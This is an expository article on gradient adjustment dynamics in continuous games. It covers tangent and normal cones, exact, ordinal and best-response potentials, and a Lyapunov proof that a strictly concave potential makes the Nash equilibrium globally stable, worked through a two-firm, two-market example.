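# Gradient adjustment in potential games: when Lyapunov arguments prove a Nash equilibrium globally stable

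## Gradient adjustment, Nash equilibrium and global stability

Gradient adjustment is a model of how players in a game change their strategies over time. All players adjust at once, each continually moving its own strategy in the direction that would raise its own payoff fastest. The model is also called the Arrow–Hurwicz process, after the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. It suits games in which a strategy is a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a price, an output or the division of a budget.

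Most work on gradient adjustment examines whether it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies at which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept, which does not itself explain how players would reach an equilibrium. *Convexity, Differential Equations, and Games* (Flåm, 2002) argues that the equilibrium requires rationality, optimality and foresight all at once, and that only a process that converges to it can justify making it a central object of study. Gradient adjustment is an appealing candidate because a player needs only the current slope of its own payoff, without forecasting the other players' moves or knowing their payoffs.

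Convergence is not automatic, however. Paths can circle forever, or end in different places depending on where they start.

### Two firms and two markets

In a game of this kind, each player i chooses a strategy xᵢ from their own feasible set and receives a payoff uᵢ(x) that depends on x, the profile of all players' strategies. Each feasible set is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and the line segment between any two of its points.

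A small example will serve throughout. Two firms each have one unit of a good to divide between two markets. Firm 1 sends a share x to market 1 and the rest, 1 − x, to market 2. Firm 2 sends y and 1 − y. The price in market 1 is 6 − s₁ and the price in market 2 is 4 − s₂, where s₁ = x + y and s₂ = 2 − x − y are the total amounts supplied. There are no costs, so firm 1's payoff is its revenue:

u₁ = x(6 − x − y) + (1 − x)(2 + x + y) = 2 + 5x + y − 2x² − 2xy.

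Firm 2's payoff is the same expression with x and y exchanged.

Player i's payoff gradient, vᵢ(x), is the vector of derivatives of its payoff with respect to its own strategy, with the other players' strategies held fixed. If we picture the player's payoff as a hill, the gradient points in the steepest uphill direction, but the hill changes shape whenever another player moves.

Firm 1's gradient has one entry per market. If the firm supplies slightly more to market 1, it earns the price, 6 − x − y, on each added unit, but it also lowers the price of the x units it already sells there, which costs it x per added unit. The first entry is therefore 6 − 2x − y. Similarly, the entry for market 2 is (2 + x + y) − (1 − x) = 1 + 2x + y.

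A payoff is own-concave if it is concave in the player's own strategy whenever the others' strategies are fixed. The walker's hill is then a dome (possibly with flat stretches), and a plane touching it at any point never passes below the surface. In symbols, for every feasible alternative zᵢ,

uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) + vᵢ(x)·(zᵢ − xᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The dot is the ordinary inner product, positive when two arrows make an acute angle and negative when they make an obtuse one. The term −2x² makes firm 1's payoff a dome in x. *Continuous-time Discounted Mirror-Descent Dynamics in Monotone Concave Games* (2019) uses the common name "concave game" for a game whose payoffs all have this property and are continuously differentiable, and the name "pseudo-gradient" for the list of all players' payoff gradients. The "pseudo" is a useful warning, since that list need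 not be the gradient of any single function; games in which it is have an exact potential.

### Directions a player can take

Both entries of Firm 1's payoff gradient are positive, so following the gradient would mean selling more in both markets. The firm cannot do this because it has only one unit to sell.

Its feasible set is a simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to a fixed total. When the vectors have two entries, the simplex is a line segment, which here runs from "everything to market 2" to "everything to market 1". When they have three, it is a filled triangle.

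The tangent cone at a strategy x is the set of directions in which x can move without leaving its feasible set. Inside the triangle, it contains every direction in the triangle's plane. On an edge, only half of those directions remain, and at a corner only a wedge. Formally, Sandholm (2009) defines the cone in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* as all vectors α(z − x) with z feasible and α ≥ 0, together with the limits of such vectors. The limits add nothing for a simplex but matter for sets with curved edges, such as a disc.

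The normal cone is the set of vectors that make no acute angle with any direction in the tangent cone. For someone standing with their back flat against a wall, it contains the arrows pointing straight into the wall. In a corner, it contains the arrows pointing straight into either wall and all those in the angle between them. On a simplex, it also contains vectors whose entries are all equal, wherever the strategy lies, because moving along such a vector would change the fixed total. In economic terms, raising the marginal revenue of both markets by the same amount gives a firm no reason to shift supply between them.

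The projection of a vector onto a set is the point of that set closest to it in Euclidean distance. By Moreau's decomposition theorem, which Sandholm states for any closed convex cone, every vector splits in exactly one way into a piece in the tangent cone and a perpendicular piece in the normal cone. These pieces are the vector's projections onto the two cones. Flåm applies this to a player's desired velocity, keeping the tangential part and suppressing the normal part, which would carry the player out of the feasible set.

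### The process and its rest points

In the gradient adjustment process, every player's velocity at every moment is its payoff gradient projected onto the tangent cone at its current strategy:

dxᵢ/dt = projection of vᵢ(x) onto the tangent cone at xᵢ, for every player i.

As long as firm 1 supplies both markets, the projection just subtracts the average of the two gradient entries from each of them. What remains in the first entry is half the difference between them, ((6 − 2x − y) − (1 + 2x + y))/2. The interior velocities are therefore

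dx/dt = (5 − 4x − 2y)/2 and dy/dt = (5 − 2x − 4y)/2.

At an endpoint, the projection can stop a firm from adjusting. If firm 1 starts wholly in market 2 and firm 2 wholly in market 1, then x = 0 and y = 1. Firm 1 moves towards market 1 at speed 3/2. The formula for firm 2 gives +1/2, but y cannot exceed 1, so its projected velocity is zero. While y stays at 1, the formula gives (1 − 2x)/2. Once x passes 1/2, this becomes negative and firm 2 starts shifting supply into market 2.

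A rest point is a strategy profile at which no player's strategy moves. Setting both interior velocities to zero and subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y. Then 6x = 5, so x = y = 5/6. No rest point has either firm's strategy at an endpoint. At x = 0, firm 1's velocity is (5 − 2y)/2, which is positive for every feasible y. At x = 1, firm 1's strategy stays fixed only if y ≤ 1/2, but then firm 2's velocity is (3 − 4y)/2, which is positive. The same argument with the firms exchanged rules out y = 0 and y = 1.

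At the equilibrium x = y = 5/6, the price is 13/3 in market 1 and 11/3 in market 2, but each firm's marginal revenue is 7/2 in both markets. Each firm earns 38/9, about 4.22. Both would earn 4.25 if each sent only 3/4 to market 1, so reaching the equilibrium does not guarantee the firms their highest joint earnings.

With own-concave payoffs, the rest points of the process are exactly the Nash equilibria. The proof has two halves.

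Suppose first that no player moves at x. Then each player's payoff gradient vᵢ(x) has zero projection onto the tangent cone, so by Moreau's theorem it lies in the normal cone. Hence vᵢ(x)·(zᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 for every feasible zᵢ. The inequality for own-concave payoffs then gives uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x), so no player gains by deviating and x is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose x is a Nash equilibrium, and let player i move a small fraction of the way towards some feasible zᵢ. The player's payoff cannot rise, so its derivative in that direction, vᵢ(x)·(zᵢ − xᵢ), is at most zero. Since this holds for every feasible zᵢ, the gradient lies in the normal cone, so its projection onto the tangent cone is zero and the player does not move.

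Only the first half, that every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, needs concavity. For example, if a single player has payoff x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the gradient vanishes at x = 0, but this is the player's worst strategy. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016) likewise states that the normal-cone condition holds at every Nash equilibrium, but that the converse requires a form of concavity.

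The projection also affects where the process can come to rest. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2020), in *Learning with minimal information in continuous games*, studied a process that keeps actions non-negative by multiplying each player's velocity by its current action. A player at zero then stays there even if a positive action would raise its payoff. In their two-player game with payoffs x₁ − x₁²/2 − 2x₂ and x₂ − x₂²/2 − 2x₁, that process has four rest points, but only (1, 1) is a Nash equilibrium. Under gradient adjustment, a player at zero in this game has a gradient of 1, so it immediately increases its action.

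### Staying near and arriving

Stability near a point means that paths starting close enough to it remain as close as one likes, but they need not converge to it. *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (Seung, 2019) gives the standard example, in which one player moves x down the gradient of the function xy and the other moves y up it. The velocities are dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so x² + y² never changes and every path that starts away from the origin circles it forever. If the function is (x² − y²)/2 instead, every path converges to the origin.

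Convergence from every starting point does not imply stability. Suppose a point moves round a circle with speed 1 − cos θ at angle θ. The speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so every path converges to θ = 0. But a path that starts just past θ = 0, however close, travels almost the whole way round to get back near it, so the equilibrium is not stable.

An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if paths that start near it stay near it and every path converges to it. It must then be the only rest point, because a path that starts at another rest point stays there. So if a game with own-concave payoffs has two Nash equilibria, neither can be globally asymptotically stable.

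Many theorems prove only local stability, meaning that paths converge to an equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Suppose a single player has payoff x²/2 − x⁴/4, which is not concave. The velocity is x − x³. Paths from positive starting points go to 1 and paths from negative ones go to −1, so both points are locally stable but neither is globally stable.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

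A Lyapunov function is smallest at the equilibrium and falls along every other path of the process, like the height of a marble that rolls down a bowl and never climbs. It is useful in practice because it requires checking only the sign of a derivative, without solving the equations of motion.

Let L be such a function, continuous on a closed and bounded set of profiles, with its minimum at x* alone. To prove stability, we draw a small ball around x*. Outside the ball, L is at least m, for some m > L(x*). Because L is continuous, it is less than m close to x*. A path that starts there cannot leave the ball, since L would have to rise to m on the way out.

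L falls along a path but cannot fall below L(x*), so it approaches some limit. If that limit were greater than L(x*), the path would stay outside some neighbourhood of x*. If L falls at no less than some fixed positive rate everywhere outside that neighbourhood, it would eventually drop below L(x*), which is impossible. So L approaches L(x*), and the path approaches x*.

When velocities are continuous, the fixed positive rate of descent follows from the region being closed and bounded. Projected velocities can jump at the boundary of the feasible set, and the rate then needs a separate argument. Flåm supplies one in a convergence proof for gradient play by assuming upper semicontinuity, which means that the rate of change of L near a point cannot jump above its value at the point. A sequence of points with ever slower descent therefore cannot converge to a point where descent is fast.

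Some authors define a Lyapunov function more loosely, which weakens the conclusion. Seung requires only that the function never increases along a path and stays constant only at rest points. Bounded paths then converge to a rest point if the rest points are isolated. If they are not, a path may never settle on one; in known cases, pure gradient motion approaches a continuum of rest points without converging to any of them. On an unbounded strategy space, one must also show that paths are bounded, which follows if L grows without limit in every direction.

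None of this gives a method for finding L. Two candidates are the squared distance to the equilibrium and the amount by which a potential function falls below its maximum.

### Arrow and Hurwicz, 1951 and 1960

Gradient adjustment began as a method of computation. *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1951) turns constrained maximisation into a search for a saddle point, where a function is at its maximum in one group of variables and at its minimum in another. One imaginary player controls the first group and moves uphill, while an opponent controls the second and moves downhill. All variables must be non-negative, so a variable at zero stays there if its prescribed motion would make it negative. This rule is the simplest form of projection onto the tangent cone.

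Arrow and Hurwicz knew that the "naive" method oscillates when the function is linear in each group of variables, as xy is. To prevent this, they raised the constraint functions to a power, which adds curvature in the first player's variables. The resulting theorem is local, showing that the first player's variables converge to their saddle-point values from any start sufficiently near the saddle point. The proof shows that distance to the saddle point does not increase. They also had to assume that no variable and its derivative were both zero at the saddle point, because they could not show that the equations had a unique solution from such positions.

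The memorandum ends with an economic interpretation in which plant managers expand an activity when its marginal social value exceeds its marginal cost, price-setters respond to excess demand, and each needs only local information.

*Stability of the Gradient Process in n-Person Games* (1960) extended the analysis to many players. Bervoets and colleagues describe the games it covered as "concave–convex". In these games, for every subset of players, the sum of their payoffs minus the sum of everyone else's must be concave in the subset's strategies and convex in the other players' strategies, and the concavity must be strict for at least one subset. Bervoets and colleagues include zero-sum games in this family and report that Arrow and Hurwicz proved global convergence for it. Rosen's 1965 theorem covers a wider class.

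The two firms' payoffs satisfy the definition. Their sum, 4 + 6(x + y) − 2(x + y)², is concave in x and y together. Firm 1's payoff minus firm 2's, 4(x − y) − 2x² + 2y², is strictly concave in x and convex in y.

But the definition leaves out games whose stability is easy to prove with a potential function. In one such game, three players with strategies p, q and r all receive the payoff −(p² + q² + r²). Adding the first two players' payoffs and subtracting the third's again gives −(p² + q² + r²). The definition requires this to be convex in r, but it is strictly concave in r. Yet each player's velocity is −2 times its own strategy, so every path converges to zero, and the shared payoff, which is an exact potential for this game, rises along the way. The 1960 paper deserves credit for the n-person process and the concave–convex theorem, but not for the later theorem about potential games.

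## Which games have a potential function

An exact potential is a single function P of all players' strategies that matches every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy while the others stay put, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

P(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

For differentiable payoffs, P is a potential function if its derivative in each player's strategy equals that player's payoff gradient. Players who each follow their own payoff gradient are then all moving in directions that increase P.

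The two firms' game has the exact potential P = 5x + 5y − 2x² − 2y² − 2xy. Subtracting P from firm 1's payoff leaves 2(1 − y)², which depends only on firm 2's strategy. In general, a game has an exact potential P if and only if each player's payoff is P plus a term that the player cannot influence.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games with finitely many players in *Potential Games* (1996), but the idea is forty years older. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten modelled traffic on a road network in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956). According to Sandholm's *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (2001), they used a potential function to characterise the equilibrium and to find conditions under which it is unique.

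### The cross-derivative test

Suppose two players each choose a single number. Player 1 raises x₁ by a small amount h, player 2 raises x₂ by k, player 1 lowers x₁ by h, and player 2 lowers x₂ by k. Both strategies end where they began, so the potential P returns to its starting value. The changes in the moving player's payoff at each of the four steps must therefore sum to zero.

Player 1's gain and loss would cancel if player 2 had stayed put. But player 2's move changed player 1's slope by about k·∂v₁/∂x₂ in the meantime. A similar mismatch arises for player 2, and the four changes sum to about hk(∂v₂/∂x₁ − ∂v₁/∂x₂). This is zero for every small loop only if the two derivatives are equal. For any number of players, the condition is

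∂²uᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for every pair of players i and j, at every profile.

In words, a small increase in j's strategy must change i's slope by as much as the same increase in i's strategy changes j's slope. When strategies are vectors, the condition applies to each entry of one player's strategy paired with each entry of the other's. *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient if the feasible set is convex and the payoffs have continuous second derivatives.

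The two firms' game has a potential function because its cross-derivatives are equal, both being −2. The game with payoffs −xy and xy, whose paths circle the origin forever, has no potential function because its cross-derivatives are −1 and 1.

Once we know that a potential exists, we can build it without integrating. Arefizadeh and colleagues move the players one at a time from a fixed profile to the profile of interest and add up the movers' payoff changes. For the two firms, we start with both wholly in market 2. Moving firm 1 from 0 to x changes its revenue by 5x − 2x². Then, with firm 1 at x, moving firm 2 from 0 to y changes firm 2's revenue by 5y − 2y² − 2xy. These two changes add up to P.

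### Applying the test on a simplex

A firm that must sell its whole capacity can only shift supply between markets, so its possible allocations form a simplex. Payoffs off the simplex are irrelevant, but ordinary partial derivatives depend on them.

The firms' strategies are (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), with one entry per market. Firm 1's revenue is x₁(6 − x₁ − y₁) + x₂(4 − x₂ − y₂), and firm 2's has the same form. This game passes the ordinary test. Adding the term (x₁ + x₂ − 1)y₁ to firm 1's revenue leaves the game unchanged, since the term is zero whenever firm 1 sells exactly one unit. But the cross-derivative of firm 1's payoff in x₁ and y₁ changes from −1 to 0 while firm 2's is still −1, so the ordinary test now fails.

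Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, solves this problem by testing only directions whose entries sum to zero. He works with large populations, but the same algebra applies to firms. Let Dᵢⱼ be the matrix of derivatives of firm i's payoff gradient with respect to firm j's strategy. The condition becomes

z·Dᵢⱼw = w·Dⱼᵢz for all vectors z and w whose entries each sum to zero.

The vector z is a shift of supply by firm i, and w is a shift by firm j. The condition requires w to change firm i's gain from z by as much as z changes firm j's gain from w. In the altered example, z and w can only be multiples of (1, −1). When both equal (1, −1), each side of the condition equals −2, so the game satisfies it, as expected.

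### Firms facing linear prices

The two-firm potential is a special case of a formula for any number of firms and markets. Let firm i sell sᵢₖ units in market k, let sₖ be the total supplied there, and let the price be aₖ − bₖsₖ with bₖ > 0. Firm i earns the sum over markets of sᵢₖ(aₖ − bₖsₖ). The potential is

P = Σₖ [aₖsₖ − ½bₖ(sₖ² + Σᵢ sᵢₖ²)].

To check this, we differentiate P with respect to sᵢₖ. The total sₖ rises one for one with sᵢₖ, so the result is aₖ − bₖsₖ − bₖsᵢₖ. This is the price minus the revenue firm i loses on the units it already sells in market k, which is its payoff gradient. The firms may have different capacities. They may also have costs, as long as each firm's cost depends only on its own sales, and we then subtract all the costs from P.

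For the two firms, a₁ = 6, a₂ = 4 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. Market 1 contributes 6x + 6y − x² − y² − xy, and market 2 contributes 5 − x − y − x² − y² − xy. Their sum is 5 + 5x + 5y − 2x² − 2y² − 2xy, and the constant 5 makes no difference.

Symmetry generally fails once a price curve bends. If the price in market k is pₖ(sₖ), firm i's payoff gradient there is pₖ + sᵢₖpₖ′. Its derivative with respect to firm j's sales is pₖ′ + sᵢₖpₖ″. Exchanging the firms gives pₖ′ + sⱼₖpₖ″, so the difference between them is

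(sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ)pₖ″.

A bend in the price curve has a larger effect on the cross-derivative of the firm that sells more in that market. For example, if the price in market 1 is 6 − s₁² instead of 6 − s₁, the cross-derivatives become −4x − 2y − 1 for firm 1 and −2x − 4y − 1 for firm 2, which are equal only when x = y.

Some games with two markets and equal capacities are exceptions. In these games, a firm that sells more than its rival in one market sells less in the other by the same amount, so the total asymmetry is (x − y)(p₁″ − p₂″), where x and y are the two firms' sales in the first market. This is zero if both price curves have the same constant curvature, as with prices 6 − s₁² and 4 − s₂².

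With three or more markets, this cancellation is impossible. If one firm shifts supply from market k to market l while the other shifts from k to m, the shifts share only market k, so an exact potential requires the asymmetry there to be zero. Every price curve must therefore be straight, at least over the range of totals at which the firms can sell different amounts. The later example of an equal-capacity oligopoly with curved prices therefore generally has no exact potential.

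Allowing idle capacity has a similar effect even with two markets, because a firm can then change its sales in one market alone. Sandholm's 2009 paper makes the corresponding point about populations whose members can opt out. The potential must then match the level of each payoff, not only the payoff differences between active strategies.

### Traffic and other large populations

Each firm in these examples is large enough to move the price. In a population game, a continuum of agents chooses among a few strategies, and no single agent affects the totals. The state x lists the mass of agents using each strategy, and Fₖ(x) is the payoff to each agent using strategy k.

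Sandholm defines a potential for such a game as a function f whose derivative in xₖ is Fₖ. A finite-player potential matches the slope of each player's payoff, whereas a population potential matches the payoffs themselves. On a simplex, f only has to match payoff differences:

∂f/∂xₖ − ∂f/∂xₗ = Fₖ − Fₗ for every pair of strategies k and l.

Linear prices show how the two versions are related. If the sellers in market k are tiny, each earns the price aₖ − bₖsₖ, and the potential is the sum of aₖsₖ − ½bₖsₖ² over all markets. The formula for firms contains the extra term −½bₖΣᵢsᵢₖ² because a firm lowers its own price when it sells more. If n firms share the market equally, this term is −½bₖsₖ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. More generally, Sandholm proves that if the suitably rescaled potentials of games with identical, anonymous players converge as the number of players grows, the limit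 is a potential for a population game.

The traffic model is the standard application. Each driver chooses a route, which is a set of streets, and the delay on street r is a function cᵣ(uᵣ) of the mass uᵣ of drivers using it. The payoff to a route is minus the sum of the delays along it. A potential is

f = −Σᵣ ∫₀^{uᵣ} cᵣ(q) dq.

Putting slightly more drivers on a route raises the load on each of its streets and no others, so the derivative of f is minus the sum of the delays on that route, as required. The symmetry condition here means that extra drivers on route A delay those on route B by the same amount as extra drivers on B delay those on A. It holds because both delays occur only on the streets that the two routes share.

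Sandholm concludes that if every delay rises with traffic, f is strictly concave and the equilibrium is unique. The loads on the streets are unique, but the number of drivers on each route may not be. Suppose every trip uses street A or B and then street C or D, and all four streets have the same delay function. Half the drivers can take A then C while the other half take B then D, or half can take A then D while the other half take B then C. Every street carries half the traffic either way, so all the routes take equally long and both splits are equilibria.

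A single population with only two strategies always has a potential, because its state moves along a line and we can integrate the payoff difference along it. In one of Sandholm's examples, the payoffs are F₁ = 4x₁ and F₂ = 3x₁ + 2x₂. The ordinary symmetry test fails, since ∂F₁/∂x₂ = 0 and ∂F₂/∂x₁ = 3. Yet f = ½x₁² + x₂² is a potential, because ∂f/∂x₁ − ∂f/∂x₂ and F₁ − F₂ both equal x₁ − 2x₂. A game between two players with two strategies each may have no potential. In matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match and the other when they differ, so the cross-derivatives have opposite signs and there is no potential.

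### Weaker kinds of potential

Many games have no exact potential but do have a function that shares some of its properties. A Lyapunov argument can use this function only if it rises under gradient adjustment.

In a weighted potential game, each player's payoff gradient is a positive constant wᵢ times the derivative of P in that player's strategy. For example, measuring one firm's revenue in dollars and another's in cents turns an exact potential game into a weighted one. Because multiplying a vector by wᵢ also multiplies its projection onto a cone by wᵢ, the weights change how fast each player adjusts, but every player still moves uphill on P.

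An ordinal potential P matches only the sign of a payoff change. When one player switches strategy, P rises if and only if that player's payoff rises. If P is smooth, it cannot fall under gradient adjustment on a simplex. A player who is moving raises its payoff by taking a short step along its velocity, so the step also raises P, and the derivative of P in that direction cannot be negative. The rate of change of P is the sum of these derivatives over the players, so it cannot be negative either.

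An ordinal potential P can have a zero derivative where a player's payoff is still rising. For example, if a single player chooses x between −1 and 1 and has payoff x, then x³ is an ordinal potential, but its slope is zero at x = 0. P may therefore have zero rate of increase during adjustment at a point that is not a rest point, so a convergence proof needs a further argument there. An ordinal potential may also be discontinuous even when all payoffs are continuous.

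No simple derivative test determines whether a game has an ordinal potential, but *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) derives conditions that such a game must satisfy. For example, a game has no ordinal potential if, near an interior equilibrium, player 1's best response rises with player 2's strategy while player 2's falls with player 1's. The players can then take turns moving along the sides of a small square around the equilibrium, with whoever moves gaining each time, and return to the start. An ordinal potential would have to rise with every move, which is impossible because the path ends where it began.

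Whether a lottery contest has an ordinal potential can depend on how the players value the prize. Each player spends xᵢ and wins with probability equal to its share of total spending X, much as Bitcoin miners compete with computing power. If player i values the prize at Vᵢ, its payoff is Vᵢxᵢ/X − xᵢ. When two players value the prize at 2 and 1, Ewerhart's formula gives best-response slopes of 1/2 and −1/4 at the equilibrium. The first player responds to higher spending by spending more, while the second responds by spending less, so there is no ordinal potential. If all players value the prize at V, the product x₁x₂…xₙ(V/X − 1) is an ordinal potential as long as everyone spends something.

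A best-response potential is a function that has the same maximisers as each player's payoff when the others' strategies are fixed. Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*, shows that the n-player lottery contest has one. For a common value V, we can use

P = V·Σᵢ<ⱼ xᵢxⱼ − X³/3.

The derivative of P with respect to xᵢ is V(X − xᵢ) − X², which is X² times the payoff gradient, V(X − xᵢ)/X² − 1. The factor X² is the same for all players and is positive as long as total spending is positive, so P rises under gradient adjustment while that condition holds.

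Yet this P is not an ordinal potential. Suppose V = 4 and player 2 spends 1. If player 1 jumps from 0 to 2, its payoff rises from 0 to 2/3, but P falls from −1/3 to −1. Both functions peak at x₁ = 1, but P falls more steeply beyond that point. Gradient adjustment avoids this problem because it never jumps over the peak.

When each player's strategy is a single number, a best-response potential is often enough for a gradient argument. If the payoff and the potential are both strictly concave in a player's own strategy and peak at the same place, they slope the same way everywhere else. When strategies are vectors, there are many uphill directions, so the two gradients can point in different directions even if the functions share a peak. Suppose a single player chooses (x, y) with payoff −10x² − y². The function P = −(x + y)² − y² is a best-response potential, since both functions are largest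 only at (0, 0). At (1, −2), the payoff gradient is (−20, 4) and the gradient of P is (2, 6). Their inner product is −16, so P falls when the player follows the payoff gradient from that point.

Arefizadeh and colleagues raise the related objection that best-response potentials may not help with dynamics other than better or best responses. Such a potential does help in the lottery contest, but only because that game's P has a stronger property than the definition requires.

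### Games that nearly have a potential

If a game has no potential, it may still be close to one that does. *Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) defines the distance δ between two games as the largest difference between them in what any player gains from any change of strategy. For games with finitely many strategies, a linear program finds the nearest exact potential game. Finding the nearest weighted or ordinal potential game is harder, because averaging two such games can produce a game that is neither.

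Their results for continuous strategies concern best-response dynamics, in which each player moves towards their current best response at a speed equal to the remaining distance. Suppose there are M players, each with a payoff that is strictly concave in their own strategy, and the nearby game's potential is differentiable and concave in each player's strategy. When some player could gain more than ε by deviating, the potential rises at a rate greater than ε − Mδ. It can therefore stop rising only at profiles where no player could gain more than Mδ by deviating.

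A stronger bound holds if the potential is strongly concave, with second derivatives between −α₁ and −α₂ in every direction, and if its maximum over each player's own strategy lies in the interior whatever the other players do. Play then converges to the set of profiles at which the potential is within α₁M(M + 1)δ/α₂ of its maximum. For two players (M = 2) with α₁ = 6 and α₂ = 2, this is 18δ. The two-firm potential has these values of α₁ and α₂, but it fails the interior condition because firm 1 does best to sell only in market 1 when firm 2 sells only in market 2.

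Candogan and colleagues also state that the final distance from the maximiser is at most proportional to δ, but this appears to be a slip. Near a smooth peak, the potential falls with the square of the distance from the maximiser, so their bound on the potential implies a distance of order √δ.

None of these results covers gradient adjustment directly, because payoffs that are close in value can have different slopes. If we assume instead that the slopes are close, a similar bound holds away from the boundary. Suppose the list of payoff gradients differs from the gradient of P by a vector of length at most η. Then P rises at a rate of at least |∇P|(|∇P| − η), which is positive wherever |∇P| > η. If P is strongly concave, it is within η²/(2α₂) of its maximum wherever |∇P| ≤ η. Along a path that stays in the interior, the gap between P and its maximum therefore either falls to η²/(2α₂) or less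 and stays there, or approaches that value.

### Why a potential is not a measure of welfare

A rising potential need not mean that anyone is better off. The potential reflects how each player's strategy changes that player's own payoff, not how it changes the payoffs of others. We could add any function of firm 2's strategy alone to firm 1's payoff, making firm 1 much better or worse off, and P would stay the same. Ermoliev and Flåm (1997) say in *Learning in Potential Games* that a potential should not be seen as a welfare indicator, and point out that the prisoner's dilemma has one.

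For example, the two firms earn more at x = y = 3/4 than at their equilibrium. Gradient adjustment from that point lowers both firms' revenue while raising the potential from 4.125 to about 4.167.

Buyers would prefer yet another outcome. The part of P equal to Σₖ(aₖsₖ − ½bₖsₖ²) is the total benefit to buyers and sellers, measured by the area under the demand curves. It is largest when both firms sell everything in market 1 (x = y = 1). The rest of P, −½ΣₖbₖΣᵢsᵢₖ², reflects each firm's reluctance to push down its own prices, and it moves the maximum of P to x = y = 5/6.

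Traffic can be inefficient in the same way. Suppose a unit mass of drivers chooses between a street that always takes an hour and one that takes u hours when a mass u of drivers use it. The potential is −(1 − u) − u²/2, which is largest at u = 1, where every trip takes an hour. Splitting the drivers equally would cut the average trip to 45 minutes.

In some population games, however, potential and total payoff rise together. Sandholm shows that this happens when all payoffs are homogeneous of the same degree k > −1, meaning that multiplying every strategy's mass by c multiplies every payoff by cᵏ. The total payoff divided by k + 1 is then a potential. For instance, if the delay on every street is proportional to its traffic, k = 1 and the potential is half the total payoff, so the equilibrium also minimises total travel time.

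## The proof that a strictly concave potential makes the equilibrium globally stable

If a game has an exact potential that is strictly concave in all players' strategies taken together, gradient adjustment leads to the same Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The short proof also bounds how long convergence takes.

We assume that each player's feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and that the game has an exact potential P. P is jointly concave, meaning that it is concave as a function of the whole profile. P is also smooth, meaning that its gradient ∇P differs between any two profiles by at most a constant K times the distance between them. We use strict concavity only at the end of the proof. We write ẋᵢ for player i's velocity dxᵢ/dt, ẋ for the list of all velocities, and D for the greatest distance between any two profiles.

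The players' payoff gradients together form ∇P. A direction is feasible for the whole profile exactly when each player's part of it is feasible for that player, so projecting each payoff gradient separately gives the same result as projecting ∇P. The players therefore jointly move in the direction of steepest feasible ascent of P, although each uses only its own payoff gradient. On a simplex, ∇P may differ from the payoff gradients by vectors whose entries are all equal, but the projection removes these.

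### Why paths exist and are unique

The standard existence theorem for differential equations assumes that velocity varies continuously with position, but projected velocities can jump, for instance when a firm has nothing left to shift into a market. We therefore use Carathéodory solutions, which are paths that satisfy the equation at almost every moment and whose change in position is the integral of the velocity.

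Claude Henry's 1973 theorem for convex sets appears to be the earliest existence result of this kind, according to *Limit Behavior and the Role of Augmentation in Projected Saddle Flows* (2020). Delgadino, Suassuna and Cabrera (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, give a full proof based on Henry's ideas. They build the path from short steps, each following the gradient for a time h and then moving to the nearest feasible point. As h shrinks, these broken paths converge to a solution, and over any fixed period the error is at most of order √h. Their proof assumes a bounded, continuously differentiable velocity field. *Timescale Limits of Linear-Threshold Networks* (2026) notes that a Lipschitz field is enough for sets with flat faces, such as simplices.

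To prove uniqueness, we compare two paths, x and x′. By Moreau's theorem, ∇P(x) = ẋ + n and ∇P(x′) = ẋ′ + n′, where n and n′ lie in the normal cones at x and x′. Half the squared distance between the paths changes at the rate

(x − x′)·(ẋ − ẋ′) = (x − x′)·(∇P(x) − ∇P(x′)) + n·(x′ − x) + n′·(x − x′).

The last two terms are zero or negative, because a normal vector never makes an acute angle with the direction towards a feasible profile. The first term is at most K|x − x′|². The distance between the two paths therefore grows by a factor of at most e^{Kt} in time t, so paths that start at the same point coincide.

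When P is concave, the first term is also zero or negative, so the distance between two paths never grows. Peypouquet and Sorin (2009), in *Evolution equations for maximal monotone operators*, apply this to a path and a slightly delayed copy of itself to show that the overall speed |ẋ| never increases.

Paths are unique only forwards in time. If a single player has payoff x on the interval from 0 to 1, the paths from 0.5 and 0.7 both reach 1 and stay there, so the starting point cannot be recovered from the final position.

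Convexity of the feasible set matters here because, without it, some starting points may have no path. *Projected Dynamical Systems on Irregular, Non-Euclidean Domains for Nonlinear Optimization* (2018) describes a non-convex set in the plane where no path starts from the origin. Two feasible directions there, up-left and up-right, are equally close to the desired velocity. A path cannot stay at the origin because neither projected velocity is zero, and it cannot leave because stable rest points accumulate at the origin on both sides.

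### The potential rises at the square of the speed

Each payoff gradient splits into the player's velocity and a perpendicular normal part, vᵢ(x) = ẋᵢ + nᵢ. By the chain rule,

dP/dt = Σᵢ vᵢ(x)·ẋᵢ = Σᵢ (ẋᵢ + nᵢ)·ẋᵢ = Σᵢ |ẋᵢ|² = |ẋ|².

Sorin and Wan (2015), in *Finite Composite Games*, use the same identity for games on simplices. Projection can slow the potential's increase, since a player's velocity is never longer than its payoff gradient, but it cannot make the potential decrease. The potential's rate of change is zero only when every player is at rest.

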